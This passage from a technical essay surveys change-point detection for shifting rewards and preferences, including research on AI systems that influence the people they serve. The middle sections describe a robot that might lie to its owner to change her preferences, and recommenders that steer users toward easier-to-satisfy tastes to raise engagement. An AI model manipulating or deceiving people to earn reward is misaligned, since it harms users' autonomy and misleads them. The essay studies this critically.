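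Shiryaev's procedure looks for one change to a known new rate. Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, can follow repeated changes to unknown rates. It keeps a probability for each possible "run length", meaning the number of observations since the last change. After every delivery, the robot does the following:

1. For each run length, it predicts the chance of an approval using only the deliveries in that run.
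2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that this prediction gave to what actually happened.
3. It moves a small fraction of the total probability, such as 1 in 1,000, to a run length of zero, in case a change has just happened. Every other run grows by one.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is considering two explanations. Either nothing has changed for 200 deliveries, of which the owner approved 160, or her taste changed 20 deliveries ago and she has approved 12 since. If all approval rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance that she won't approve the next delivery is 20% under the first explanation and 41% under the second. If she doesn't approve it, the odds of a recent change roughly double.

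These probabilities also help the robot decide how much old data to use. If most of the probability is on a run length of about 20, it should estimate her current approval mainly from the last 20 deliveries. Developers of language models sometimes gradually give old preference data less weight instead. The run-length method's weakness is that someone has to specify how often changes happen and which new rates are plausible. A robot that expects frequent changes will mistake bad luck for a new taste and discard good data.

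### Gradual drift and many monitors

CUSUM and the run-length method both assume changes are abrupt. With the slowly wearing button contact, recorded approval is still 76% after five weeks. Each delivery then provides only about a twentieth as much evidence of a change as it would after the full fall. If the robot makes ten trips a day, a CUSUM designed to detect 60% approval will tend to stay near zero until about week 12, when recorded approval falls below 71%. By then the robot will have made around 750 deliveries, whereas it would need 88 to detect an abrupt fall.

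Regularly updating the old rate could make a gradual change even harder to detect. A robot that compared each week with the previous one would see a fall of less than one percentage point every time, and might never raise an alarm. It needs to keep some old data for comparison, even if it no longer uses them to choose its actions.

Monitoring many streams of data produces more false alarms. Suppose a company has robots in 1,000 homes, and each has a monitor that gives one false alarm per 10,000 deliveries. The company can expect its first false alarm by the time every robot has made ten deliveries. To have only one false alarm across all the homes in the time each robot makes 10,000 deliveries, the company would have to set each monitor to give one per 10 million deliveries. The delay in detecting a change in each home would then rise from about 88 deliveries to about 154.

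If the same change affects many homes at once, the company can detect it sooner by combining their data. Adding up the scores works well if a software fault affects every button. But if the fault affects only 10 homes, those homes together add an average of about 1 to the total for each round of deliveries, while the other 990 subtract about 91. Xie and colleagues describe one solution, which assumes that each home has a small probability ϱ of being affected and adds up ln(1 − ϱ + ϱ × likelihood ratio) instead. If ϱ is 1%, an unaffected home can subtract no more than about 0.01 from the total, so the affected homes have more influence.

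### Change points in comparisons

When people choose between two responses, CUSUM works as it does for the robot. If the share of votes for response A falls from 80% to 60%, CUSUM again takes about 88 votes to detect the change.

If the robot's button loses presses at random, every delivery looks worse. Comparisons avoid this problem because losing votes at random leaves the share of votes for A unchanged. But comparisons can't show that people have come to like everything less, because the votes depend only on the differences between scores.

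The number of pairs is a bigger difficulty, because 100 chatbots form 4,950 possible pairs, and collecting 88 votes on each would take more than 430,000 votes. The Bradley-Terry model uses only one score per chatbot to predict the results for every pair, so a vote on any pair helps to estimate the results for the others.

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, used the model to find changes in a completed record of comparisons. They assume that somebody compares one randomly chosen pair at a time, and that all the scores stay constant between change points. Their method splits the record into segments, fits a set of scores to each, and looks for the split with the lowest cost:

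cost = (sum of the segments' negative log-likelihoods) + γ × (number of segments)

The negative log-likelihood is lower when the fitted scores make the actual votes more probable. Extra segments always improve the fit or leave it the same, so without the penalty γ the method would find changes everywhere. Li and colleagues choose γ by fitting the change points to half of the comparisons and checking how well they predict the other half.

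A record of T comparisons can be split in 2^(T−1) ways, far too many to try them all. Dynamic programming avoids this by reusing the best splits of shorter records. If the last change in the first 1,000 comparisons came after number 600, the best split is the best split of the first 600, which the algorithm has already found, plus one final segment. The algorithm therefore only needs to try the possible positions of the last change. A second step searches again around each estimated change point to locate it more precisely.

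Li and colleagues proved that the method finds the right number of changes, and locates them accurately, if the record is long enough and the changes are sufficiently large and far apart. When any two of the n items can meet, their condition is:

Δ κ² ≥ B K n² log(Tn) / p⁴

Here Δ is the smallest number of comparisons between two changes, K is the number of changes, and p is a lower limit on any item's chance of winning a comparison. B is a factor that grows without limit, possibly slowly, as the record gets longer. κ is the size of the smallest jump, where the square of a jump's size is the sum of the squared changes in all the items' scores.

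Halving the size of the jump quadruples the required spacing between changes. Doubling the number of chatbots also quadruples it, apart from the logarithm, if only one chatbot's score changes. If all their scores change by similar amounts, κ² doubles too, so the spacing only has to double. The condition leaves B unspecified, so it doesn't give an exact number of votes, but it implies that a change affecting one item among many can be very hard to find.

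In simulations with 10 to 100 items and two or three large changes, such as a complete reversal of the ranking, the method found the right number of changes in all 400 trials. Its average error in locating them was 9 to 13 comparisons, in records where the changes were 500 to 2,000 comparisons apart. Another method, which repeatedly splits the data in two, found the right number of changes in all 100 trials with 10 items, but in only 40 of 100 with 20 items.

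Weaker changes were much harder to find. Li and colleagues ran another simulation with 20 items and three changes, 800 comparisons apart. At each change, they shuffled the scores of some of the items:

| Share of items shuffled | Trials with the right number of changes | Trials with too few | Trials with too many | Average location error, in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 of 100 | 27 | 6 | 363 |
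| 75% | 91 of 100 | 8 | 1 | 114 |
| 100% | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Even the weakest of these changes gave half of the items new scores, whereas a modest shift in how people judge one kind of response could be much smaller. The simulated votes also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real votes may not.

### Adding attributes of the items

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, added known attributes of the items to the model. They split the score of item i into two parts:

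θᵢ = αᵢ + zᵢ · β

The vector zᵢ lists the item's attributes, β gives the weight of each attribute, and αᵢ is whatever the attributes don't explain. For a chatbot, the attributes might include the average length of its answers. If the weight on length changes from positive to negative at a change point, people may have started to prefer shorter answers. This is more informative than a list of chatbots whose scores rose or fell.

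The attributes help describe a change, but they shouldn't make it easier to detect. Since αᵢ can take up any remainder, every set of Bradley-Terry scores can be split this way. As long as the attributes stay fixed, the model with attributes fits the votes exactly as well as the model without them.

Han and Lee reported better detection than with the method of Li and colleagues. In simulations with 10 items and five attributes, their method found the right number of changes in 96% of trials, against 60% for the older method. With 50 items and longer records, the figures were 97% and 95%. But their method also did better without attributes, at 98% against 85% with 10 items, so the advantage probably comes from how it chooses the number of changes. It picks the model that lets a computer store the whole record in the fewest bits, instead of tuning a penalty. Storing the location and scores of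 each extra segment takes bits, so the method adds a segment only if it makes the votes sufficiently more predictable.

### Three analyses of the same basketball games

Both papers analysed games between 24 National Basketball Association teams from the 1980–81 season to 2015–16. Each game is a comparison that one team wins, so the Bradley-Terry model applies in the same way. Li and colleagues found seven change points, while the method they compared theirs with found four. Han and Lee found nine, five of them at the same season boundaries as in the earlier paper.

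In the fit by Li and colleagues, the Chicago Bulls had the highest score of all 24 teams from the middle of the 1991–92 season to 1997–98, and the lowest from 1998–99 to 2003–04. The Bulls' estimated chance of beating the San Antonio Spurs fell from 62% to 11%. Li and colleagues link this change point to the retirement of their star player, Michael Jordan, in 1998.

Jordan's retirement is a convincing explanation, but it comes from basketball history and not from the model. One could also easily find a notable event near almost any change point in 36 seasons, so such explanations are weak evidence that a method found the right number of changes. Three methods found four, seven and nine changes, which suggests that the number depends heavily on the method.

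One reason may be that teams also improve and decline gradually, and a method that allows only abrupt changes has to represent a slow decline as a series of steps. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the scores change smoothly. It estimates the scores at any moment by fitting the model to all the games, with more weight on those played around that time. This uses the data less efficiently. If all pairs play equally often, halving the error takes about eight times as many games, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with four times as many when the scores are constant.

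Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, combine the two approaches. They let scores drift, group items with similar scores, and look for times when group membership changes. A chatbot could therefore slowly lose popularity without creating a change point until it left its group. This would suit a developer who wants to know about important changes in the ranking, but it would be a poor early warning of drift.

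### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm from any of these tests is evidence that the distribution of the data has changed. How strong that evidence is depends on the false alarm rate and on how well the test's assumptions fit. Identifying the cause also requires comparing the possible changes with each other. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) studies procedures that detect a change and then choose its cause from a list. The paper assumes that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every two candidates is greater than zero.

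The slippery floor and the changed taste meet this condition. Both lead to rewards on 54% of trips, but the robot fails to reach the desk on 32.5% of trips with the slippery floor and 10% with the changed taste. If the owner's taste has changed, the divergence between the two explanations is 0.235 per trip, so about 20 trips after the change are typically enough to favour the correct explanation by 100 to 1.

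The changed taste and the faulty button don't meet this condition. Every possible log is as probable under one as under the other, so the divergence between them is zero. The robot can tell within about 100 trips that one of them has probably happened, but it needs other information, such as recorded approval of the owner's medicine, to determine which.

An alarm about votes on chatbots can have several causes. The voters may have changed their minds, different people may be voting, they may be asking different questions, or a developer may have updated one of the chatbots. The new scores can help narrow down the cause. If one chatbot's score jumps while the differences between the others stay the same, an update to that chatbot is a likely explanation. If the scores of chatbots that nobody has updated move relative to one another, the cause must be a change in the voters, their questions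 or the way the website collects votes.

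## Objectives that the agent itself has changed

Suppose the household has tested the button and ruled out the brother, and the robot's alarm turns out to be right. The owner now prefers parcels on the side table. The robot may still have a reason not to follow the change, because the robot may have caused it. It may have left parcels on the table for months until she got used to finding them there, or falsely told her that parcels were damaging the desk. Either way, her preference is sincere and a working button records her approval, so a robot that only tries to collect approvals would be rewarded for changing her mind.

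### Preferences that an agent can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The dynamics describe the person as well as the world:

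T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which θ never changes.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two states judge the system's actions very differently:

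| Action | Reward according to natural Bob | Reward according to influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

One apparently reasonable objective is to maximise the reward that Bob feels at each moment. If he starts in his natural state, doing nothing for n steps gives a total reward of 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100n − 200. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing him is better over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100).

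Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person whose preferences can change once and never change back. If the agent can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, maximising the reward felt at each moment favours causing the change, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

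Planning only two steps ahead would protect Bob, but short-sighted planning causes other problems. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

### Freezing the original objective

The designers could instead judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. If he starts in his natural state, the system will never show him conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will always show them, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again periodically may not help, since a system that keeps him a conspiracy theorist will keep getting the same answer.

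Freezing the objective doesn't guarantee that the system will leave a person's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial reward will urge him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, with a penalty of 10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

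### Which preferences should count

A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In the example of Bob, his natural reward function gives ten steps of doing nothing a score of 100 and ten steps of conspiracy theories −1,000. His influenced reward function gives doing nothing −1,000 and conspiracy theories 1,000. The system already knows both reward functions and exactly how its actions change Bob, so more data about them would not resolve the disagreement.

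Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. The table shows what each recommends when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek has not yet become a poet:

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence |
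| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
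| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD reliably leave both men alone, because both are very cautious. Constrained real-time reward would forbid a tutor from changing what a student cares about. ParetoUD allows influence only if no version of the person would rather have been left alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

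The examples are small, and their results depend on the numbers chosen. If natural Bob had rated the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influencing him would increase the total reward only from the thirteenth step. Adding up the rewards also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute. The comparison therefore shows that each notion can fail, but not how often.

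Another example suggests that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to being nudged and +10 to being left alone. Once she has energy, the rewards are +100 and −100 respectively. These are the same numbers as Bob's, and the nudge changes her state just as the conspiracy theories change his. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only the rewards and the dynamics must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them would require other information, such as whether the system had lied.

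### Estimating what the agent changed

A rule could also depend on how much of the change the agent caused. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their preferences could take, compared with a policy of doing nothing. A before-and-after comparison can't measure this influence, because people also change on their own. Suppose the owner's approval of the side table rises from 70% to 85%. If approval rises from 70% to 80% among similar people who have no robot, the robot probably caused about 5 of the 15 points.

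In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to make such estimates before a new recommender reaches any users. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users, each containing ten rounds of recommendations and the user's choices. The network estimated a user's current preferences and how these would develop under other recommenders. Their baseline was the preferences users would develop under random recommendations, which they called "natural preference shifts".

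They then compared recommenders by how much the simulated users valued the items they chose. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of all three scores in the table, and the others only engagement:

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Value according to initial preferences | Value according to natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
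| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Without its influence, they would on average have disliked what they ended up choosing. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by almost 30%.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would not know. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's value under natural preferences at 2.05, and the true value was −1.09. A developer relying on these estimates would have picked the safer system but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

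The method also assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the designer can't learn this from behaviour alone, although a somewhat wrong assumption did little harm to the results in these simulations. Random recommendations are an imperfect baseline because they can also change what people like. The researchers deliberately built an environment that rewards manipulation, so the results don't show how common manipulation is on real platforms.

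### Measuring influence on real people

With real people, researchers can estimate the baseline by randomly assigning some of them to a comparison group. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked them before and after whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

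| Assigned topic | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

Personal conversations raised the preference for AI by about 13 points compared with non-personal ones. Every group used the chatbot, so this estimates the effect of the topic. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Survey answers may not match whom people actually turn to.

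Even if the chatbot caused the change, it may have done so by giving people better information. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated an AI's emotional support more highly after a five-minute conversation than they had expected to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes such learning about one's own desires from a change in values. If people are only learning, an agent can keep serving the same underlying preferences with better information about them.

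Deliberate influence can be much harder to detect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If opinion is evenly split, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, but fewer than 100 for a 21-point effect. So a company with millions of users could detect such quiet influence, but a household could not.

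The effects of persuasion can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. An agent that adopted the new opinions at once would have followed a change that mostly disappeared. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgment among 53 people grew over two weeks.

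### Influence that people may want

Teachers, therapists and friends all change what people want, and few people object. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, the important question is how the agent changed someone's mind, not whether it did. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that developers need to understand how a change came about before deciding whether an AI should follow it.

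People can approve of a system that has misled them, as influenced Bob did, so asking whether they are happy with the influence is not enough. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, though telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. People who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more, than those who heard arguments against it. But later corrections reversed the effect on belief, which suggests that a better test is to give people accurate information and see whether the new preference survives.

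Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and should do so within limits. Under their proposal, a system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate or create lasting conflict between their short-term wants and deeper values. People should endorse the result in retrospect, and the less certain the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open. There is also a budget for influence:

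Δ(t) = d(average θ at time t with the system, average θ at time t under the baseline)

Here d measures the distance between two sets of preferences. Δ(t) must stay below a limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay within the budget.

The rule about factual beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since the trainer can nudge her without telling her anything false. Retrospective endorsement could not distinguish them, because Bob is delighted after being influenced. The budget, if applied to a group of users, would also fail to detect a system that pushed half of them in one direction and half equally far in the other, because their average preferences would stay the same. Comparing the whole distribution of preferences would reveal the split.

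Kanwal and Tran have not tested their proposal, and they leave open how large the budget should be and what baseline to use. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. A teaching program that greatly changes a student's interests might far exceed its budget when compared with no teaching, but use almost none of it when compared with a good tutor.

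## Simulated agents that separate reward changes from environment changes

Before the robot concludes that its owner's taste has changed, it has to rule out a change in the floor. On every trip, it can predict where the parcel will end up and how likely the owner is to approve, given where it actually ends up. If only one of these predictions starts to fail, that indicates whether the floor or the owner's taste has changed.

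Suppose the robot makes 200 trips after its reward rate falls to 54%. It expects to reach the desk on 180 of them and to receive approval for 80% of the parcels it delivers.

| Cause | Arrivals expected | Arrivals observed | Approvals expected for those arrivals | Approvals observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 180 | 135 | 108 | 108 |
| Changed taste | 180 | 180 | 144 | 108 |

The robot earns 108 rewards whether the floor is slippery or the owner's taste has changed. If the floor is slippery, arrivals are more than ten standard deviations below the prediction, but approvals are exactly what the robot would expect for the 135 parcels that arrive. If the owner's taste has changed, arrivals match the prediction, but approvals are almost seven standard deviations too low.

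There are four possible combinations:

| Next state | Reward | What has changed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | As predicted | Nothing that the agent's actions reveal | A new opinion of a table the robot never uses |
| Not as predicted | As predicted | The dynamics | A waxed floor |
| As predicted | Not as predicted | The observed reward | A changed taste, a faulty button or another rater |
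| Not as predicted | Not as predicted | Both, or something that affects both | A waxed floor and a changed taste, or a faulty camera |

Misperception can produce the same patterns as the last two rows. A faulty button looks just like a change in the owner's taste. If the camera doesn't detect parcels on the desk, the robot thinks it has missed the desk, and the owner seems to approve of parcels that never arrived.

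The method also depends on what the robot uses to predict the reward. If it predicts only that heading for the desk earns a reward 72% of the time, a waxed floor will make this prediction fail too. It has to take into account where the parcel ended up, as in this formula for the probability of the next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s:

P(s′, r | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(r | s, a, s′)

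Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM adds up splits into one part for the state and one for the reward. An agent could keep a separate total for each, but most of the agents researchers have built don't.

### Alarms that leave the cause open

The simplest monitors track only the agent's performance. Detecting a change this way is difficult while the agent is still learning, because its rewards change whenever its policy does. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by estimating how one reference policy would have performed in both the old and the new data. They give more weight to episodes that the reference policy would have been especially likely to produce. If nothing has changed, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Each significant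 difference adds 1 to a running total, each insignificant one subtracts 1, and the agent raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Canonaco and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. In four settings with 50 runs each, it raised no false alarms and missed no changes. It took an average of 3.7 to 4.8 rounds of 100 episodes to detect a change. But the researchers disturbed only the velocity of the pendulum or the car, never the reward function. A new reward function that lowered performance should also set off the alarm, and the agent would respond the same way, by resetting the optimiser that adjusts its policy. The researchers left identifying the type of change to future work.

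Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning*, instead test whether the optimal Q-function has changed. This function gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. With γ again as the discount factor, the formula is:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′]

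A new reward function changes r, and new dynamics change how often each s′ occurs, so either can change Q. In the test, which the paper's 2022 preprint describes in detail, the researchers estimate Q separately from the data before and after each possible change point. They measure the average difference between the two estimates, giving less weight to change points near the ends of the record, and use the largest result as their test statistic. They then simulate how large this statistic would be by chance.

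The preprint tests this on abrupt and gradual changes in either the rewards or the dynamics. Each simulation has 25 or 100 people and 100 time steps, with the change in the middle. The test had a false alarm rate of about the intended 5% and detected all four types of change, though it needed more data for gradual ones. In another simulation, it raised too many false alarms when the data began exactly at the change point.

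A change in Q can trigger the test without changing the best action. For example, reward shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

### Step counts of medical interns

Li, Shi and colleagues also applied their test to a 2018 study of medical interns in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, an app had a one-in-four chance of sending an intern suggestions for being more active. The reward was the intern's average daily step count. The researchers suspected that interns might get used to the messages or tired of them, so a message that once helped might later do harm.

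They looked for changes in the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well different message-sending policies would have worked. They found a recent change among 141 interns in emergency medicine, signs of at least two changes among 211 in paediatrics, and none among 125 in family practice.

For the emergency interns, a policy learned only from data after the change outperformed one learned from all the data by an estimated 130 to 170 steps a day. For the paediatric interns, it did worse by about 40 to 110 steps. The researchers suggest that conditions after the latest change resembled those before the earlier one, so the discarded data would have been useful. They estimated these differences from records and did not try the new policies on interns.

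In this study the reward is the step count by definition, so the reward function can't change. An intern who loses interest in walking will respond differently to messages, and in the app's model this is a change in the dynamics. A preference change is therefore a reward change only if the designers defined the reward by what people want rather than by what they do.

### One model for states and rewards

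Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that predicts both the next state and the reward but combines the errors into one score. The agent keeps a library of "contexts", each with its own predictive model and policy. At every step it runs a CUSUM for each stored context, comparing that context's predictions with those of the current one, and another for an unknown context whose predictions would differ by a set amount. The agent returns to a stored context's policy if that context fits the observations best, and starts a new model if the unknown context does.

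They tested it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that has to keep to a target speed. At different times they broke a joint, added a headwind or changed the target speed, which affects only the reward. The agent generally detected changes within a few steps and reused its old policies when familiar conditions returned. It did not create a separate context for the wind, which barely changed how the runner moved.

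This agent can use an alarm to identify its current context, but not to determine whether the goal or the body has changed. When the runner first gets a new target speed, the agent also starts a new model of the body, even though the body hasn't changed.

Alegre and colleagues could have used the same calculation to partly diagnose the change. In their model, the errors in the reward and in each state measurement are independent, so the score is a sum with one term for each. The agent could check which terms had caused the alarm. The result would still be ambiguous, because the model predicts the reward from the previous state and the action. A broken joint that slowed the runner would affect the reward's term as well as the others.

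### Separate hidden factors

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that represents the two kinds of change separately. It assumes that hidden numbers describe the current conditions, with one set, θˢ, for the dynamics and another, θʳ, for the reward:

next state = f(state, action, θˢ, noise)

reward = h(state, action, θʳ, noise)

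For the delivery robot, θˢ might be how slippery the floor is and θʳ how much the owner likes parcels on her desk. Each set can change over time, but its new values depend only on its own previous values. The agent also learns which parts of the state affect which others, so it can ignore anything that doesn't affect the reward.

Neural networks estimate the hidden numbers θˢ and θʳ from recent experience. The agent trains the networks by using their estimates to reconstruct the current state and reward and to predict the next ones. Its policy chooses actions based on the state and these estimates.

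Feng and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, one can identify from enough data which parts of the state have changing dynamics and whether the reward function changes. The proof uses the date as a substitute for the hidden numbers. If the reward function is constant, knowing the date doesn't help predict the reward once the state and action are known. The robot can therefore check whether approval depends on the date among only the parcels that reached the desk. To test the floor, it can check whether trips with the same starting point and action are less likely to succeed on later dates.

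The result doesn't recover the hidden numbers themselves, and it needs several assumptions:

- The agent observes everything relevant apart from the hidden numbers, and no other hidden cause affects several of the variables it observes.
- Parts of the state affect one another only from one step to the next, never within the same step.
- Variables are statistically independent exactly when the network of causes implies that they should be. Two influences that happened to cancel out would violate this.
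- The hidden numbers change smoothly over time.
- No new causal links appear, although existing ones can become stronger or weaker.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent has to work out the state from camera images.

The researchers compared their agent with three others that adapt to change. They also tested an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores change, and an "oracle" that receives the true conditions. The table gives the average final returns over ten runs when conditions changed between episodes. Higher is better, so for Half-Cheetah the best scores are those closest to zero:

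| Simulated robot and change | Separate factors | Best of the other adaptive agents | Ordinary algorithm | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, wind only | −32.6 | −70.1 | −113.4 | −24.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, target speed only | −38.7 | −53.1 | −131.5 | −10.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, both | −36.2 | −38.6 | −105.3 | −15.2 |
| Minitaur (four-legged), mass and target speed | 40.2 | 21.5 | −8.7 | 43.0 |

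Separate factors should help most when the reward and the environment both change. They did for Minitaur, but for Half-Cheetah the advantage over two of the three other adaptive agents was not statistically significant. In both tests, the two changes followed the same wave, so the target speed was highest exactly when the wind was strongest or the robot heaviest. A single hidden number could have described both changes, so these are weak tests of whether the agent can tell them apart. Letting the wind and target speed vary independently would be a better test.

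The learned factors provide more direct evidence. When only the target speed changed, the estimates of θʳ were similar for similar speeds and tended to be further apart for different ones. The researchers also found that using one network to estimate a mixed set of factors made the agent perform worse when both the reward and the environment changed. But they did not report whether θʳ stayed constant when only the wind changed, as a diagnosis requires.

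These experiments don't measure false alarms or detection delays either. For abrupt changes, the agent is given the times when a change can happen, such as the start of each episode, and only has to estimate the new conditions.

*Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a later system, uses a single hidden context for both dynamics and rewards. Feng, Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, four consecutive observations are enough to recover this context up to an invertible transformation. This is enough for choosing actions, but not for telling whether the dynamics or the rewards changed. Suppose the true context consists of the floor's slipperiness x and the owner's taste y. The agent might instead learn x + y and x − y, from which x and y can be calculated. If only the owner's taste changed, both learned numbers would change, and the agent couldn't identify the cause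 without knowing the transformation.

### When the best action reveals nothing

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward may never collect the data it needs to detect a change. Suppose a shop sells either 5 or 10 items a day, with equal probability, and stocks 10 every morning. Demand then changes to either 5 or 15. The shop still sells 5 or 10 items with equal probability, so its sales records look the same as before. If it had stocked 15, it would have sold 15 on the first busy day, which would come after two days on average. But it would have stored at least five unsold items every day before the change.

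The policy that earns the most is not always the one that detects a change soonest, which Chen and colleagues call a trade-off between reward and detection. They show that in inventory problems like this one, an agent detects a change in demand fastest by keeping the stock full at all times. The detection delay is inversely proportional to the average information per step, which depends on the agent's actions.

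If no reward is greater than M and an agent detects a change d steps late, it loses at most about d × M in reward compared with an agent that knew when the change happened. More informative actions are worth taking only if detecting the change sooner saves more reward than the agent gives up by taking them.

One solution is to give up reward for information only when there is already some reason to suspect a change. Taposh Banerjee, Miao Liu and Jonathan How proposed this in 2017, using a CUSUM with two thresholds. The agent normally takes the highest-reward actions. It switches to more informative ones when the total passes the lower threshold, and raises an alarm if the total passes the upper one. However, this doesn't work if the highest-reward actions give no information, as in the shop, because the total will never reach the lower threshold. The shop would have to stock 15 items now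 and then, whether or not there was any reason to suspect a change.

### Separate tests for rewards and transitions

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) schedules such tests in advance. It adds change detection to an ordinary learning algorithm and occasionally runs a "probing episode", in which the agent takes random actions in the states it is monitoring. The algorithm doesn't learn from these episodes, because the random actions could distort what it learns.

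DARLING keeps one set of records for the rewards that follow each action in each state, and another for the states that come next. It runs a generalized likelihood ratio test on every record. This provides almost all the information needed to tell whether the rewards or the dynamics changed, but DARLING doesn't use it. When a test on either set detects a change, DARLING deletes all its records and restarts the learning algorithm.

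The researchers measure performance by regret, here the total reward lost compared with an agent that always uses the best policy for current conditions. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and N changes over T episodes, they prove that the regret grows no faster than

√(S × A × H³ × N × T)

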